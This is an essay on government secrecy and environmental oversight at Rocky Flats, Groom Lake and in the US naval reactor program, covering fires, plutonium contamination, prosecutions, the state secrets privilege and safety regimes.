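After the 1957 fire, the plant switched to glass-fiber filters in at least two layers. It was slower to install sprinklers because water could set off a nuclear chain reaction. In 1968 it put about 1.2 million pounds of Plexiglas and Benelex, a dense wood-fiber board, around the gloveboxes to shield workers from neutrons. The shielding cut their radiation doses, but it could burn. A new storage container made of the same materials also kept the heat detectors from sensing a fire in the plutonium inside.

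On Sunday, May 11, 1969, a disk of pressed plutonium chips ignited and set fire to the shielding. The fire had burned for a long time before an alarm sounded at 2:27 p.m. Workers had begun installing sprinklers, but the first-floor sprinklers did not work yet. Within 25 minutes the fire had spread along a conveyor line from Building 776 into the adjoining Building 777. Carbon dioxide failed again, and the fire captain decided to use water, although the plant had told its firefighters to be extremely careful with it.

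The two buildings held about 3,400 kilograms of plutonium. Campbell lists several reasons why no chain reaction started, including the careful spacing of the plutonium and a crust that formed over the burning metal, but he sums them up as luck. The roof held, most of the ventilation kept running, and only part of one set of filters failed, so nearly all the plutonium stayed inside. One firefighter inhaled a significant amount. The fire caused about $26 million in damage.

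In 1970 General Edward Giller, the AEC's director of military applications, told Congress that if the firefighters had failed, "hundreds of square miles could be involved in radiation exposure and cleanup". Yet the official in charge of nuclear emergency planning at the plant had told the AEC's investigators that serious off-site contamination was impossible, so the plant needed no plan for off-site damage. During the fire, the plant called in no outside fire crews, set up no roadblocks beyond its perimeter, and informed local authorities only later.

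After the 1957 fire, the plant replaced its flammable filters, and its fear of a chain reaction was a serious reason to hesitate over sprinklers. Albright and O'Neill are therefore too sweeping when they argue that secrecy and the pressure to produce led the plant to ignore the lessons of that fire. The Benelex shielding is harder to defend, because a 1967 report had found that the material keeps burning once lit, and the plant still installed it before the sprinklers were ready. In a civilian factory, a fire marshal or an insurer might have objected.

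### Plutonium beyond the fence

After the 1969 fire, a group of independent scientists, the Colorado Committee on Environmental Information, tested the soil around the plant and found plutonium outside the fence. The AEC then sent its own Health and Safety Laboratory, which also found plutonium but concluded that the recent fire was not the source, because the contamination spread out from a field where the plant had stored drums of waste oil.

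The AEC was right about the source, but its answer revealed an older problem. In 1958 the plant had begun storing drums of plutonium-contaminated oil outdoors while it looked for a way to dispose of them. It found the first leak in 1959 and started adding a rust inhibitor to the oil. By 1964 many drums were deteriorating, and air samplers at the east fence were picking up contamination after high winds. When removal began in 1967, the field held about 5,240 drums, roughly two-thirds of them contaminated with plutonium.

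Clearing the field temporarily made the problem worse by exposing the soil to the wind. The plant did not finish covering the area with asphalt until November 1969. The plant estimated that 86 grams of plutonium had leaked into the ground, though later researchers also considered an upper figure of 800 grams. DOE has attributed 99 percent of the plutonium that left the site to these drums, but critics suspected that the two fires contributed more than the remaining 1 percent.

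Dow explained the leaks in a letter to the state health department in 1970, about eleven years after finding the first leak. Unlike Hanford's iodine, plutonium stays in soil for thousands of years, so scientists without security clearances could find it themselves.

### The raid

Since 1980, US law has required anyone who stores, treats or burns hazardous waste to have a permit. After the court in *LEAF v. Hodel* ruled that this law applied to DOE's weapons plants, DOE argued that the law did not cover chemicals mixed with radioactive material. By 1987 it had conceded most of this point, but it then claimed an exemption for "residues", mixed waste from which it said it might someday recover plutonium. A federal judge rejected that claim in 1990.

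These arguments helped keep inspectors out. The report of Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992), which later heard the criminal case, says that from 1985 to 1989 DOE refused almost every request by the EPA or the state to inspect the plant, citing national security or a lack of jurisdiction. In late 1985, only two of DOE's own employees at the site, out of about 55, worked on environmental and safety matters, both part-time.

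The FBI began its investigation in 1987, after the plant applied to the state for a waste permit. Among other things, agents suspected Rockwell of burning waste at night in an incinerator that regulators thought was closed. On June 6, 1989, FBI and EPA agents raided the plant with a search warrant. Exchange Monitor's *Groups Want Information on Closure of Rocky Flats Weapons Plant* reports that they took 135 boxes of records from the plant and another 49 from DOE offices in Albuquerque.

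In August, federal judge Sherman Finesilver convened a grand jury of 23 Colorado citizens. A grand jury hears the prosecution's evidence in secret and decides whether to charge anyone. The Los Angeles Times' *Showdown at Rocky Flats* (1993) describes what the jurors heard from 110 witnesses over about two years. Much of it concerned pondcrete, sludge from waste ponds that Rockwell had mixed with cement and stored outdoors in blocks. Some blocks stayed soft and leaked. One worker testified that when he warned his foreman, he was told to cap them with concrete so inspectors would not notice. A DOE inspector testified that after he reported leaks, the plant's manager put up a fence to keep him away from the blocks. The jurors also learned that in February 1989 chromic acid had spilled into the sewage system and the plant had then sprayed the contaminated water onto frozen fields, where it ran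 off into creeks.

### The plea

By August 1991 the jurors wanted to indict five Rockwell managers, three DOE managers, Rockwell itself and EG&G, which had replaced it at the plant. They did not know that prosecutors had been negotiating a plea with Rockwell for nine months. In November the prosecutors told them about a settlement that charged no individuals. Mike Norton, the US attorney in Denver, refused to sign the jurors' indictments, and they would not endorse his.

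Norton filed the charges himself. In March 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to five felonies and five misdemeanors under the hazardous waste and clean water laws and agreed to pay $18.5 million. In return, the Justice Department promised not to prosecute Rockwell's employees, according to a later court opinion, *Rockwell International Corp. v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (Tatel, 2001). The EPA and the state health department agreed not to seek further penalties for conduct the government already knew about.

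A House subcommittee led by Howard Wolpe of Michigan investigated the deal and published a harsh report in January 1993, concluding that prosecutors had bargained away "the truth" about the plant. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant*, the subcommittee said Rockwell's earnings from running Rocky Flats between 1987 and 1989, the period of the company's crimes, exceeded the fine by about $4 million.

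Prosecutors pointed out the fine was four times the previous record for hazardous waste violations. Hassler (1994) writes in *Congressional Oversight of Federal Environmental Prosecutions* that no earlier fine at a DOE site had exceeded about $100,000. Hassler had worked on the case at the Justice Department, so he was defending his former colleagues, but he found a significant error in the Wolpe report. The report blamed officials in Washington for undervaluing the case, but the prosecutor who wanted the smallest settlement, $1 million, worked in Denver, as did the one who wanted $20 million.

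### Why no individual was charged

Norton said that prosecutors had charged the "most serious crimes for which we have readily provable evidence". They had found no proof of the most sensational allegation, the secret burning at night. Hassler reports that the lead prosecutors and the lead EPA agent concluded that no such burning took place after DOE ordered the incinerator shut down. The lead FBI agent disagreed.

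Some of the conduct prosecutors could prove was not a crime. Congress had exempted DOE's plants from Occupational Safety and Health Administration rules, so prosecutors could not use evidence that Rockwell had endangered workers. They also told the grand jurors that the Clean Water Act did not prohibit the plant from releasing radioactive material into rivers and reservoirs, citing a 1976 Supreme Court decision.

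Ken Fimberg, the lead prosecutor, gave Wolpe's subcommittee another reason. He had expected to find a few people breaking the rules, but he found an institution where breaking them was normal. DOE itself had approved using the incinerator for hazardous waste. It also had no lawful way to dispose of much of its mixed waste, so the plant could not operate without violating the law. "How do you indict a culture?" Fimberg asked. Wolpe replied that a culture is made up of individuals and that this defense was close to the one used at the Nuremberg trials.

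Edith Holleman, the subcommittee's lawyer, thought prosecutors could have charged people with lying. DOE and Rockwell had avoided waste regulation by claiming that the incinerator recovered plutonium. The prosecutors wrote in their own sentencing memorandum that the incinerator had not recovered plutonium since at least 1980.

The prosecutors were probably right that a jury might have acquitted managers who followed DOE's instructions. Their claim that the plea gave up no individual cases is less convincing. Fimberg conceded that without the settlement they "would have wrestled further" over charging people, and the promise not to prosecute Rockwell's employees ended that effort.

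The Justice Department reviewed its own work in 1994 and found "no basis" for the subcommittee's sweeping criticisms. It published the review but withheld 386 pages of supporting material, mostly internal memos and correspondence with the EPA. Rockwell sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act and lost. The department relied on the act's exemption for internal deliberations and legal advice, so ordinary legal secrecy was enough to keep those pages from the public.

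### The grand jury's report

When Finesilver convened the jurors in 1989, he had told them that they could write a report. The prosecutors in Denver wanted one too. But in November 1991, officials at the Justice Department in Washington decided that the law allowed such reports only in cases of organized crime. The jurors wrote theirs anyway, without the prosecutors' help, on a computer that belonged to Ken Peck, a lawyer on the jury. Nineteen of the 23 jurors signed it.

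In their report, the grand jurors accused DOE and its contractors of running an "on-going criminal enterprise," criticized the EPA and the state for tolerating it, and called for the plant to close. Finesilver sealed the report, saying that it did not meet legal standards and that the evidence did not support all of it. Holleman, who sympathized with the jurors, agreed that it was not fit to publish as written.

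In September 1992 *Westword*, a Denver weekly, published excerpts of the grand jury's report. Finesilver asked the Justice Department to investigate the leak, and in December the department told the jurors that they were under investigation. In January 1993 Finesilver released an edited version of the report with the prosecutors' objections attached. The full text later appeared online despite the court's order, as High Country News' *The secret's out* reported.

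The released version described years of illegal storage, refused inspections and regulators who gave up, but it contained no major secrets. The EPA's regional supervisor for hazardous waste had admitted to the jurors that his agency would not have let a private company break the law so badly or for so long. Much of the evidence is still not public, and in 2019 local groups petitioned a federal court to release documents the grand jury had seen.

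### Who pays for a contractor's mistakes

The government promised to cover the losses of companies that ran nuclear weapons plants. The AEC had offered this indemnity because private insurers would not cover the risk of a nuclear disaster and companies would not take it on alone. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the government also covered claims by members of the public harmed in a nuclear accident. DOE usually repaid its contractors' legal costs and fines too. The Rockwell plea was the first time a DOE contractor, rather than taxpayers, paid its own fine.

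An indemnity ensures that victims can collect compensation, but it also weakens a contractor's reason to be careful. Rockwell might miss a production target if it spent money on waste storage, while the government would probably pay for the consequences of neglecting the waste. The grand jury found that DOE made this worse by paying Rockwell millions of dollars in performance bonuses on top of its costs. Between 1985 and 1989, the criteria for these bonuses did not include compliance with environmental law, so Rockwell could earn them most easily by meeting weapons production goals and ignoring the waste.

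A contractor without indemnity might refuse the work or charge far more. In negotiations over a 1991 cleanup agreement, DOE implied that EG&G would leave if the agreement contained penalties. As a compromise, Congress in 1988 kept the indemnity but allowed DOE to fine contractors for breaking its nuclear safety rules, although it exempted several institutions that ran laboratories. Under this system, the agency that hires a contractor must also decide whether to punish it.

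### *Department of Energy v. Ohio*

Fining DOE itself was harder. The Justice Department held that one federal agency could not sue another, which kept the EPA from taking DOE to court. According to the grand jury, the EPA's regional administrator in Denver refused to sign the 1991 agreement because it set no penalties for missing its requirements. The EPA's second-in-command in Washington then took over the negotiations and signed a version without penalties.

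States had tried to fill the gap. Ohio sued DOE over pollution from Fernald, a uranium plant near Cincinnati, and sought fines for past violations. DOE invoked sovereign immunity, the principle that nobody can sue the federal government for money unless Congress has clearly agreed to it. The Supreme Court sided with DOE in *Department of Energy v. Ohio* in April 1992, a month after Rockwell's plea. It held that, under the clean water and hazardous waste laws, a court could fine a federal agency to make it obey an order, but a state could not fine it for past violations.

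The ruling meant that a federal plant could break these laws without being fined until a court ordered it to stop. Congress responded within six months with the Federal Facility Compliance Act of October 1992, which let states and the EPA fine federal agencies for past and continuing violations of hazardous waste law. The act also confirmed that federal employees could face criminal charges under that law. It required DOE to list its mixed waste and plan how to treat it, and gave DOE three years before states could fine it for storing such waste illegally. The act did not change the Clean Water Act, so the Court's ruling still protected federal agencies from punitive fines for water pollution.

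### The neighbors' lawsuit and the health studies

In January 1990 landowners near Rocky Flats sued Dow and Rockwell, arguing that plutonium had contaminated thousands of properties and lowered their value. In 2006 a jury agreed, and with interest the judgment came to more than $900 million. An appeals court overturned the judgment in 2010, partly because the trial judge had not required proof of actual damage to the land. In 2015 the same court let the owners pursue the award under Colorado's ordinary nuisance law. The companies settled for $375 million in 2016, and the federal government paid because it had indemnified them.

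The settlement concerned property and does not show that anyone became ill. Carl Johnson, the health director of Jefferson County, where the plant stood, reported in 1981 that cancer was more common in areas with more plutonium in the soil. Other researchers reanalyzed the data in 1987 and found that the link disappeared when they accounted for how close people lived to central Denver, because city dwellers had more cancer in general.

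After the raid, DOE paid for a larger study, which the state ran. RAC, the firm that carried out the second phase, says in its summary, *Rocky Flats Historical Public Exposures Project*, that neighbors were exposed mainly by inhaling plutonium from routine operations, the 1957 fire and the drum field. *Estimated Exposure and Lifetime Cancer Incidence Risk from 903 Area Plutonium Releases* (Rood and Grogan, 1999) uses air samples and weather records to estimate how much plutonium from the drum field people in different places breathed in. It then calculates the added cancer risk for seven types of resident, including an infant, an office worker in Denver and a rancher just east of the plant.

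One of the ranchers had the highest risk. The central estimate was one extra case of cancer for every million people with the same exposure, and the upper estimate was 33. Both figures fall within the range that the EPA generally treats as acceptable. They are calculations from incomplete records and do not count actual cases. The state health department later compared cancer records from 1990 to 2014 and found that overall rates near the plant were about the same as in the rest of the Denver area.

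The state study did not cover the plant's workers, who had much closer contact with plutonium. Its findings for neighbors also depend on the 1969 fire having stayed inside the building. Albright and O'Neill accept that the public suffered little harm but argue that the plant still exposed people to an unacceptable risk.

### How far ordinary law reached

Rocky Flats can support the view that secrecy leads to danger or the view that ordinary law can deal with a secret plant. The evidence for the first view comes mostly from the years before 1970, when people in Denver could not object to burning filters, leaking drums or missing emergency plans because they did not know about them. But ChemRisk's researchers searched the plant's accident records, including classified ones, and found no major release likely to have affected public health that the plant had not already reported to the public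 or the responsible agencies.

The raid is the best evidence for the second view. Rocky Flats was still the country's main source of pits when the FBI arrived, whereas outside enforcement reached Hanford after the government had stopped needing its plutonium. Production at Rocky Flats stopped in November 1989, and GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Complex* (1992) shows that DOE was still working through safety and environmental problems preventing a restart. Investigators got their warrant mainly with documents the plant had filed with the state, so they did not need to uncover weapons secrets to build their case.

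But this depended on a few people choosing to act. Fimberg told the subcommittee that DOE had 16 plants, some of them worse than Rocky Flats, and that he saw no prosecutors taking on the others. DOE could also have asked the president to exempt the plant from hazardous waste law on national security grounds, though according to the grand jury it never did.

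## Groom Lake: environmental exemptions and the state secrets privilege

The Air Force base known as Area 51 lies beside Groom Lake, a dry lake bed in southern Nevada, and the military tests secret aircraft there. Unlike Rocky Flats, the base received a presidential exemption from hazardous waste law. Former workers sued in 1994, saying they had breathed smoke from burning toxic waste. They lost, but their lawsuits got inspectors into the base.

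### The workers and their two lawsuits

The workers said the base burned hazardous waste in open trenches in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The Spokesman-Review reported that they described working in thick, poisonous smoke for several years. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press says they blamed the smoke for breathing trouble, cancers and skin rashes. No court ever tested these claims, so outsiders cannot say how much of the illness, if any, came from the burning.

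Six former workers and the widow of another sued in August 1994, according to *In Camera Review of Classified Environmental Impact Statements* (Mendelsohn, 1996). Most of them used the name John Doe. Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, represented them. Both of their lawsuits relied on the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, a hazardous waste law that private citizens can sue to enforce. The law had been applied to DOE's weapons plants ten years earlier.

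In *Frost v. Perry*, the workers accused the Air Force of illegally storing, treating and disposing of waste. They asked the court to declare that the Air Force had broken the law, stop it from burning and transporting waste, and impose penalties. In the other case, which became *Kasza v. Browner*, they sued the EPA for failing to inspect the base and publish its findings. Mendelsohn writes that the workers also wanted damages, but the remedies listed in *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), the Ninth Circuit's ruling on both cases, don't include compensation for illness. Winning would mainly have given them information and ended any burning still going on.

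The Air Force first refused to admit or deny that the base existed. If the workers could not prove it did, the court would have no jurisdiction over it. Turley was prepared to call Russian embassy staff to testify that their government knew about the base. The Air Force dropped this argument but still refused to name the place, so the judges called it "the operating location near Groom Lake".

The same Justice Department lawyers defended both the Air Force and the EPA, the agency that was supposed to police the Air Force. The workers objected to this conflict of interest, but the judges let the lawyers continue to represent both. Another office in the department investigated whether anyone at the base had committed environmental crimes, and ended its investigation before the appeals court ruled.

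### An inspection and an exemption

The lawsuit against the EPA got further. Four months after the workers filed it, the agency began an inspection of the base that lasted from December 1994 to March 1995. The Air Force gave the EPA an inventory of its waste, and Nevada officials with security clearances received the inspection report. In May 1995 the Air Force agreed in writing that the EPA would keep its access.

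In August, federal judge Philip Pro ruled that the inspection had settled that part of the lawsuit. But the waste law also required the EPA to make the inventory and the report public, and Pro found no exception in it for classified documents. Only the president could waive the requirement, so Pro gave the EPA time to request a waiver.

On September 29, 1995, President Clinton exempted Groom Lake from any waste rule "that would require the disclosure of classified information" to people without authorization. The exemption left all other legal requirements in force (Federal Register, 1995). The Air Force still had to handle its waste lawfully and let the EPA in, but the public could not read the results.

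Congress had written similar clauses into its laws on air pollution, water pollution, drinking water and noise. The Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions from Environmental Law for the Department of Defense (DOD)* (2008) explains that under most of these laws only the president can grant an exemption, which lasts one or two years and can be renewed. The exemption must usually be in the "paramount interest of the United States". None of the laws defines this phrase, so the president decides what it means. Under the waste law, he must tell Congress each January which exemptions he has granted.

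### *Reynolds* and the accident report

In the lawsuit against the Air Force, the government relied on the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence when disclosure would endanger national security. Judges created this privilege, and its modern form comes from *United States v. Reynolds*, a 1953 Supreme Court case.

In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people on board. The widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to show it even to the judge. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the Air Force said the report contained information about the plane's secret mission and top-secret electronic equipment.

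The Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. It held that the head of the department concerned must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. A judge must then decide whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets, without forcing the government to reveal them. If the judge finds that there is, the privilege is absolute, however badly the other side needs the evidence.

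The families learned what was in the report about half a century after the crash. The Center for Effective Government's *Government Lied in Landmark Secrecy Case* (2003) describes more than 250 pages of declassified documents, which traced the accident to poor maintenance and training, not to the secret equipment. The families asked the courts to reopen the case, arguing that the Air Force had lied. The Supreme Court declined, and an appeals court later ruled unanimously that the Air Force had not committed fraud, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

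The Air Force may have exaggerated rather than lied, because an accident report can mention secret equipment that did not cause the accident. But the widows only needed to know why the plane had crashed, and no judge checked whether the Air Force could safely tell them.

The privilege is still strong. In 2022 the Supreme Court let the government use it to withhold evidence about the CIA's detention of Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay. *Chamber of Secrets* (Murphy, 2025) discusses the case.

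### How the workers lost

On February 21, 1995, Air Force Secretary Sheila Widnall claimed the state secrets privilege over ten categories of information about Groom Lake. Most were predictable for a secret base, such as program names, missions and intelligence methods, but the tenth was "security sensitive environmental data". The Air Force would neither confirm nor deny that the base had ever held hazardous waste, and the workers could not win on any of their eleven claims without proving that it had.

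To decide whether the case could continue, Judge Pro read a secret statement by General Thomas Moorman, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, which neither the workers nor their lawyer, Turley, could see. In *Frost v. Perry* (1996), decided in the federal district court in Nevada, Pro held that the privilege covered anything relevant in two workers' own sworn statements. He also rejected photographs that, according to Turley, showed a jet and painted buildings at the base, partly because Turley had no firsthand knowledge of what they showed.

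The workers argued that the government could not use the privilege to hide crimes. Pro answered that the privilege would no longer exist if "mere allegations of criminal conduct" could defeat it. He ruled for the Air Force in March 1996.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the result in January 1998. Its judges also read the classified statements, so the government's claim got more scrutiny than the one in *Reynolds* had, but they concluded that the subject of the lawsuit was itself a state secret. In November the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *High court won't review "state secrets" privilege in 'Area 51' case* (1998). The last ruling, the Ninth Circuit's *Kasza v. Whitman* (2003), denied legal fees to Helen Frost, one of the workers' widows. It also let the government black out parts of the transcript of a hearing about an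 Air Force manual that the workers had said was already public.

Judge A. Wallace Tashima agreed with the outcome in 1998 but objected to part of the reasoning. Congress had given only the president the power to grant exemptions from the waste law, and had required him to renew them yearly and report them. Tashima wrote that the majority's approach would let the head of any department withhold the same information without the president's approval, and without ever having to renew the claim or report it to Congress.

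The order of events supports Tashima. Widnall claimed the privilege seven months before Clinton signed the exemption, and Clinton signed it only because a judge had ruled against the EPA in the other case.

### An environmental review that no court can check

The Air Force could cite a Supreme Court case about nuclear weapons in Hawaii to support its refusal to confirm or deny that there was waste at the base. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project before going ahead, and to publish the study. In the late 1970s the Navy built 48 earth-covered bunkers at West Loch, on Oahu, that could hold nuclear weapons. It would not say whether it meant to keep any there, and it decided that the construction did not need a full study.

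Local groups sued, pointing out that three airfields were nearby and that the Navy had not considered the risk of a nuclear accident. As a compromise, an appeals court proposed that the Navy publish a "hypothetical" study of what could happen if it stored nuclear weapons at West Loch, without admitting that it planned to.

In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Navy did not have to write a "hypothetical" environmental impact statement on storing nuclear weapons at a facility in Hawaii, because Congress had never provided for such a document. If the Navy did propose to store nuclear weapons there, it would have to write a study for its own use, though it could keep the study secret. But nobody could prove in court whether the Navy had made such a proposal, so whether it had obeyed the law was "beyond judicial scrutiny in this case".

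Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but stressed that the law made no exception for secret projects. He thought an honest internal study was especially important when the public could not take part in the decision. No one outside the Navy could enforce that duty, though the Navy may well have taken it seriously.

Mendelsohn proposed that judges read classified environmental studies in private to check that agencies had complied. At least one appeals court has declined to do so. Groom Lake also shows that private review may not help much if the judge asks only whether the secrets are real. Pro and the appeals judges read secret documents and, based on them, ended the case without deciding whether anyone had burned waste illegally.

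### The case for keeping waste secret

Residues of unusual coatings, fuels or metals in a base's waste could help a foreign engineer work out what its aircraft are made of. The Air Force was familiar with this kind of analysis, having used the Green Run to practice estimating Soviet plutonium production from waste gases.

Widnall also relied on what the Air Force calls the mosaic theory, the idea that harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined. This is often true, but the theory has no obvious limit. At Groom Lake it covered even whether the site had any hazardous waste, which almost any airfield has.

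Some of the information may also have been less sensitive than the Air Force claimed. In 2006 a researcher found a publicly available Air Force safety manual for the F-117A stealth fighter, and the Federation of American Scientists posted the manual on its website. A Las Vegas newspaper reported that it contained warnings for emergency crews that the Area 51 workers had never received. The manual dated from 2005, by which time the plane was no longer secret, so it does not prove that the Air Force could have released the same information in 1995.

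Clinton's exemption is easier to defend than Widnall's claim. An elected official signed and published it, it lasted one year, and it lifted only the duty to disclose. Presidential exemptions from environmental laws were also rare. In 1996 GAO found only one other in more than 15 years, which President Carter granted in 1980 so that the government could move thousands of Cuban and Haitian refugees to Fort Allen, a base in Puerto Rico.

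Later the Pentagon sought broader exemptions, arguing that it could not ask the president about every training exercise. Congress loosened the rules on migratory birds, marine mammals and the habitats of endangered species. But it turned down repeated requests for exemptions from the laws on air pollution, waste and toxic cleanup, which more directly protect human health. In 2008 GAO found that environmental rules had delayed or changed some training, but the Pentagon's data did not show that the rules had made its forces less ready for war overall.

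Presidents still grant individual exemptions. In April 2026 President Trump exempted Air Force jet training in Idaho, Oregon and Nevada from many Clean Water Act requirements. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents this as removing unnecessary obstacles to combat training. The exemption goes further than Clinton's because it lifts rules on pollution itself. But the White House's *Presidential Determination Concerning the Air Force’s Jet Fighter Training Operations* (2026) is public and expires on April 20, 2027, so opponents know what to challenge and when it comes up for renewal.

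### Does the exemption still apply?

The latest published renewal of Groom Lake's environmental exemption appears to be the White House's *Classified Information Concerning the Air Force’s Operating Location Near Groom Lake, Nevada* (2003), which President Bush signed that September. In a 2022 public records request, *1994-1997 EPA Reports on Area 51 / Groom Lake / Nellis*, a freelance reporter named Phelan argued that the exemption had therefore lapsed and asked the EPA for its inspection reports. An EPA lawyer checked that he meant Area 51, and the agency then replied that it had no records.

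The reply did not explain whether the EPA had lost the reports, destroyed them or left the only copies with the Air Force. In 1995, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments had recommended that the EPA permanently keep important documents related to its oversight of secret programs, and a government working group had agreed in a draft response.

Even if the exemption has lapsed, the reports may stay secret. Both Clinton and Bush added a sentence saying the exemption did not imply that the law would otherwise require disclosure. Government lawyers had argued that the criminal law against revealing secrets overrides the waste law, and the Ninth Circuit declined to decide that question. The Freedom of Information Act also exempts classified records.

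### Inspectors with clearances

With the public and the workers shut out, the EPA's inspectors were the main outside check on Groom Lake. Their security clearances let them enter the base and read its classified information. They wrote a classified report, shared it with cleared state officials, and told the public only that they had completed the inspection. The EPA could also return. The head of its enforcement office for federal facilities told auditors that the agency was meeting its responsibilities at the base.

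The auditors wanted to know whether the EPA could do the same elsewhere. Bernice Steinhardt of GAO presented their findings to a Senate committee in March 1996. *Environmental Oversight of Classified Federal Research* (Steinhardt, 1996) reports that the EPA had two people with high-level clearances to review classified environmental impact statements, the studies at issue in the Hawaii case, and that they saw perhaps two or three a year.

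That was partly because the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency had historically failed to submit statements, classified or not. The EPA officials assigned to the first two agencies did not know whom to contact there. The Air Force official responsible for checking such studies could not recall seeing any for Groom Lake. He said his office might not have a need to know about all of them, in which case a clearance would not have been enough.

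The EPA had other staff cleared to inspect secret sites, but it had no complete list of those sites. It depended on agencies to report their sites, send in monitoring data and let inspectors in. The EPA's enforcement chief was unsure how many other sites were like Groom Lake. His office was negotiating an agreement to cover all classified Air Force sites, but it expected little extra money for the work and was already overseeing the cleanup of 154 contaminated federal sites.

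Agencies could also avoid EPA review of a secret project by writing a shorter study. In 1994 the government secretly moved highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan to Oak Ridge, Tennessee. DOE wrote a detailed classified assessment, but the EPA did not have to review it because it was not a full impact statement. The public learned of the assessment after the uranium had arrived. Secrecy was justified because advance notice could have helped thieves, but DOE could still have shown the assessment to cleared reviewers at the EPA.

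GAO relied mostly on unclassified interviews, so it may have missed some secret oversight arrangements and secret presidential exemptions. Its findings are also thirty years old, but they still show that inspectors need more than a clearance to be effective. They also need to know where to look and have the authority and staff to go there.

The workers at Groom Lake knew about the trenches because they had worked beside them, and Judge Philip Pro found that the EPA had inspected the site because the workers sued. The inspectors arrived more than a decade after the burning the workers described, and the appeals court refused to order an investigation of earlier years. Whatever the inspectors found, they could not tell the workers or their doctors what had been in the smoke.

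## Naval reactors: strict safety outside civilian licensing

The US Navy's reactors are the strongest historical evidence that a secret program can regulate itself safely. Their designs are secret, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not license them, and the organization that builds them also sets and enforces their safety rules. The Atomic Energy Commission had much the same powers over its weapons plants. Yet the Navy has run reactors at sea since 1955 and reports that none has had an accident.

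### One director in two departments

Hyman Rickover, then a Navy captain, started the program in 1948 and ran it for more than 33 years, working for both the Navy and the AEC. When he retired in early 1982, President Reagan preserved the arrangement in Executive Order 12344. Under the order, one director runs the program in both the Navy and the Department of Energy (Reagan Library, 1982). The director may be a civilian or an officer but must have technical training and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. The president approves the appointment, which lasts eight years unless the two departments' secretaries agree to shorten or extend it.

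A later president can normally revoke an executive order, but Congress has protected this one since 1984. A December 2025 law, now in the U.S. Code as *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), again keeps it in force "until changed by law". Most military officers change jobs every two or three years, but a director who stays for eight years is likely to still be in charge when an early shortcut causes trouble.

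The director is responsible for the reactors from research and design through operation to disposal, and for radiation protection and for choosing and training crews. Engineers at headquarters make all major technical decisions. In each shipyard, a representative reports to the director, not to the shipyard's managers, and has at least one assistant who audits radiation safety full-time.

Rickover interviewed officer candidates himself, and his successors have continued the practice. According to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), operators spend 24 weeks in the classroom and 24 training at a working reactor, and they must qualify again when they join a ship. Officers must also pass an engineering examination set by headquarters. Anyone taking command of a nuclear ship must complete a further course at headquarters.

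The program also tries to catch mistakes while they are small. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026) explains that staff must report as a "deficiency" anything involving radiation that they could have done better. More serious faults, called incidents, go to the director. As the work improved, the program widened its definition of an incident to include smaller and smaller faults. This keeps reports coming in when serious mistakes are rare, but it also means nobody can judge progress by counting incidents.

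### The safety record

At the end of 2024 the program was operating 97 reactors and had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation. It reports that in that time it had no reactor accidents and no release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment.

Even an accident-free record of this length leaves some uncertainty about the accident rate. If the rate were one accident every 2,500 reactor-years, the program would still have had about a 5 percent chance of having none so far. With 97 reactors, that rate would mean an accident about every 26 years.

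Radiation doses in the naval reactors program are very low. In 2025 the average was 0.009 rem for monitored shipyard workers and 0.006 rem for the fleet, while federal rules allow 5 rem a year. Nobody in the program has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979. The program adopted the 5-rem limit in 1967, 27 years before it became binding on civilian nuclear plants.

The Navy also looks for radioactivity in the harbors its nuclear ships use. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) lists 1,306 samples of harbor sediment from 2025, none of which contained detectable cobalt-60, the main radioactive metal in the reactors' cooling water. Every year since 1971, the ships and their bases together have released less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity within 12 miles of shore.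 By comparison, Hanford's Green Run released thousands of curies of iodine in a single night. The Navy's figure excludes tritium and carbon-14. The program releases these in larger amounts, but they are much less hazardous per curie.

Program staff wrote both reports, and the director, Admiral Bill Houston, approved them.

### *Thresher* and SUBSAFE

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive, killing 112 crew members and 17 civilians. *45th Anniversary Of The Loss Of USS Thresher* (Eccles, 2008) summarizes the findings of a Navy court of inquiry and congressional hearings. The most probable cause was a failed seawater pipe that flooded the engine room. The flooding probably caused the reactor to shut down, leaving the submarine without enough power to climb. The naval reactor program doesn't count this as a reactor accident, and samples taken near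 the wreck have shown no leak from the fuel.

The U.S. Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive. In December it founded SUBSAFE, a program meant to give "maximum reasonable assurance" that a submarine's hull will keep water out and that the crew can recover from flooding (Eccles 2014, *A Culture of Safety*). SUBSAFE covers only flooding, and Rickover's organization is responsible for reactor safety.

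Under SUBSAFE, the Navy must be able to show that every critical part is sound. NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, keeps records that trace materials back through smelting, sometimes to the quarry. A submarine may not dive to its full depth without certification.

SUBSAFE also divides authority. A submarine's program manager manages cost and schedule but can choose only among options that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third group checks the work. Sullivan told Congress that his office held the technical authority (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011), a book on accident prevention, presents SUBSAFE as a model of a successful safety program.

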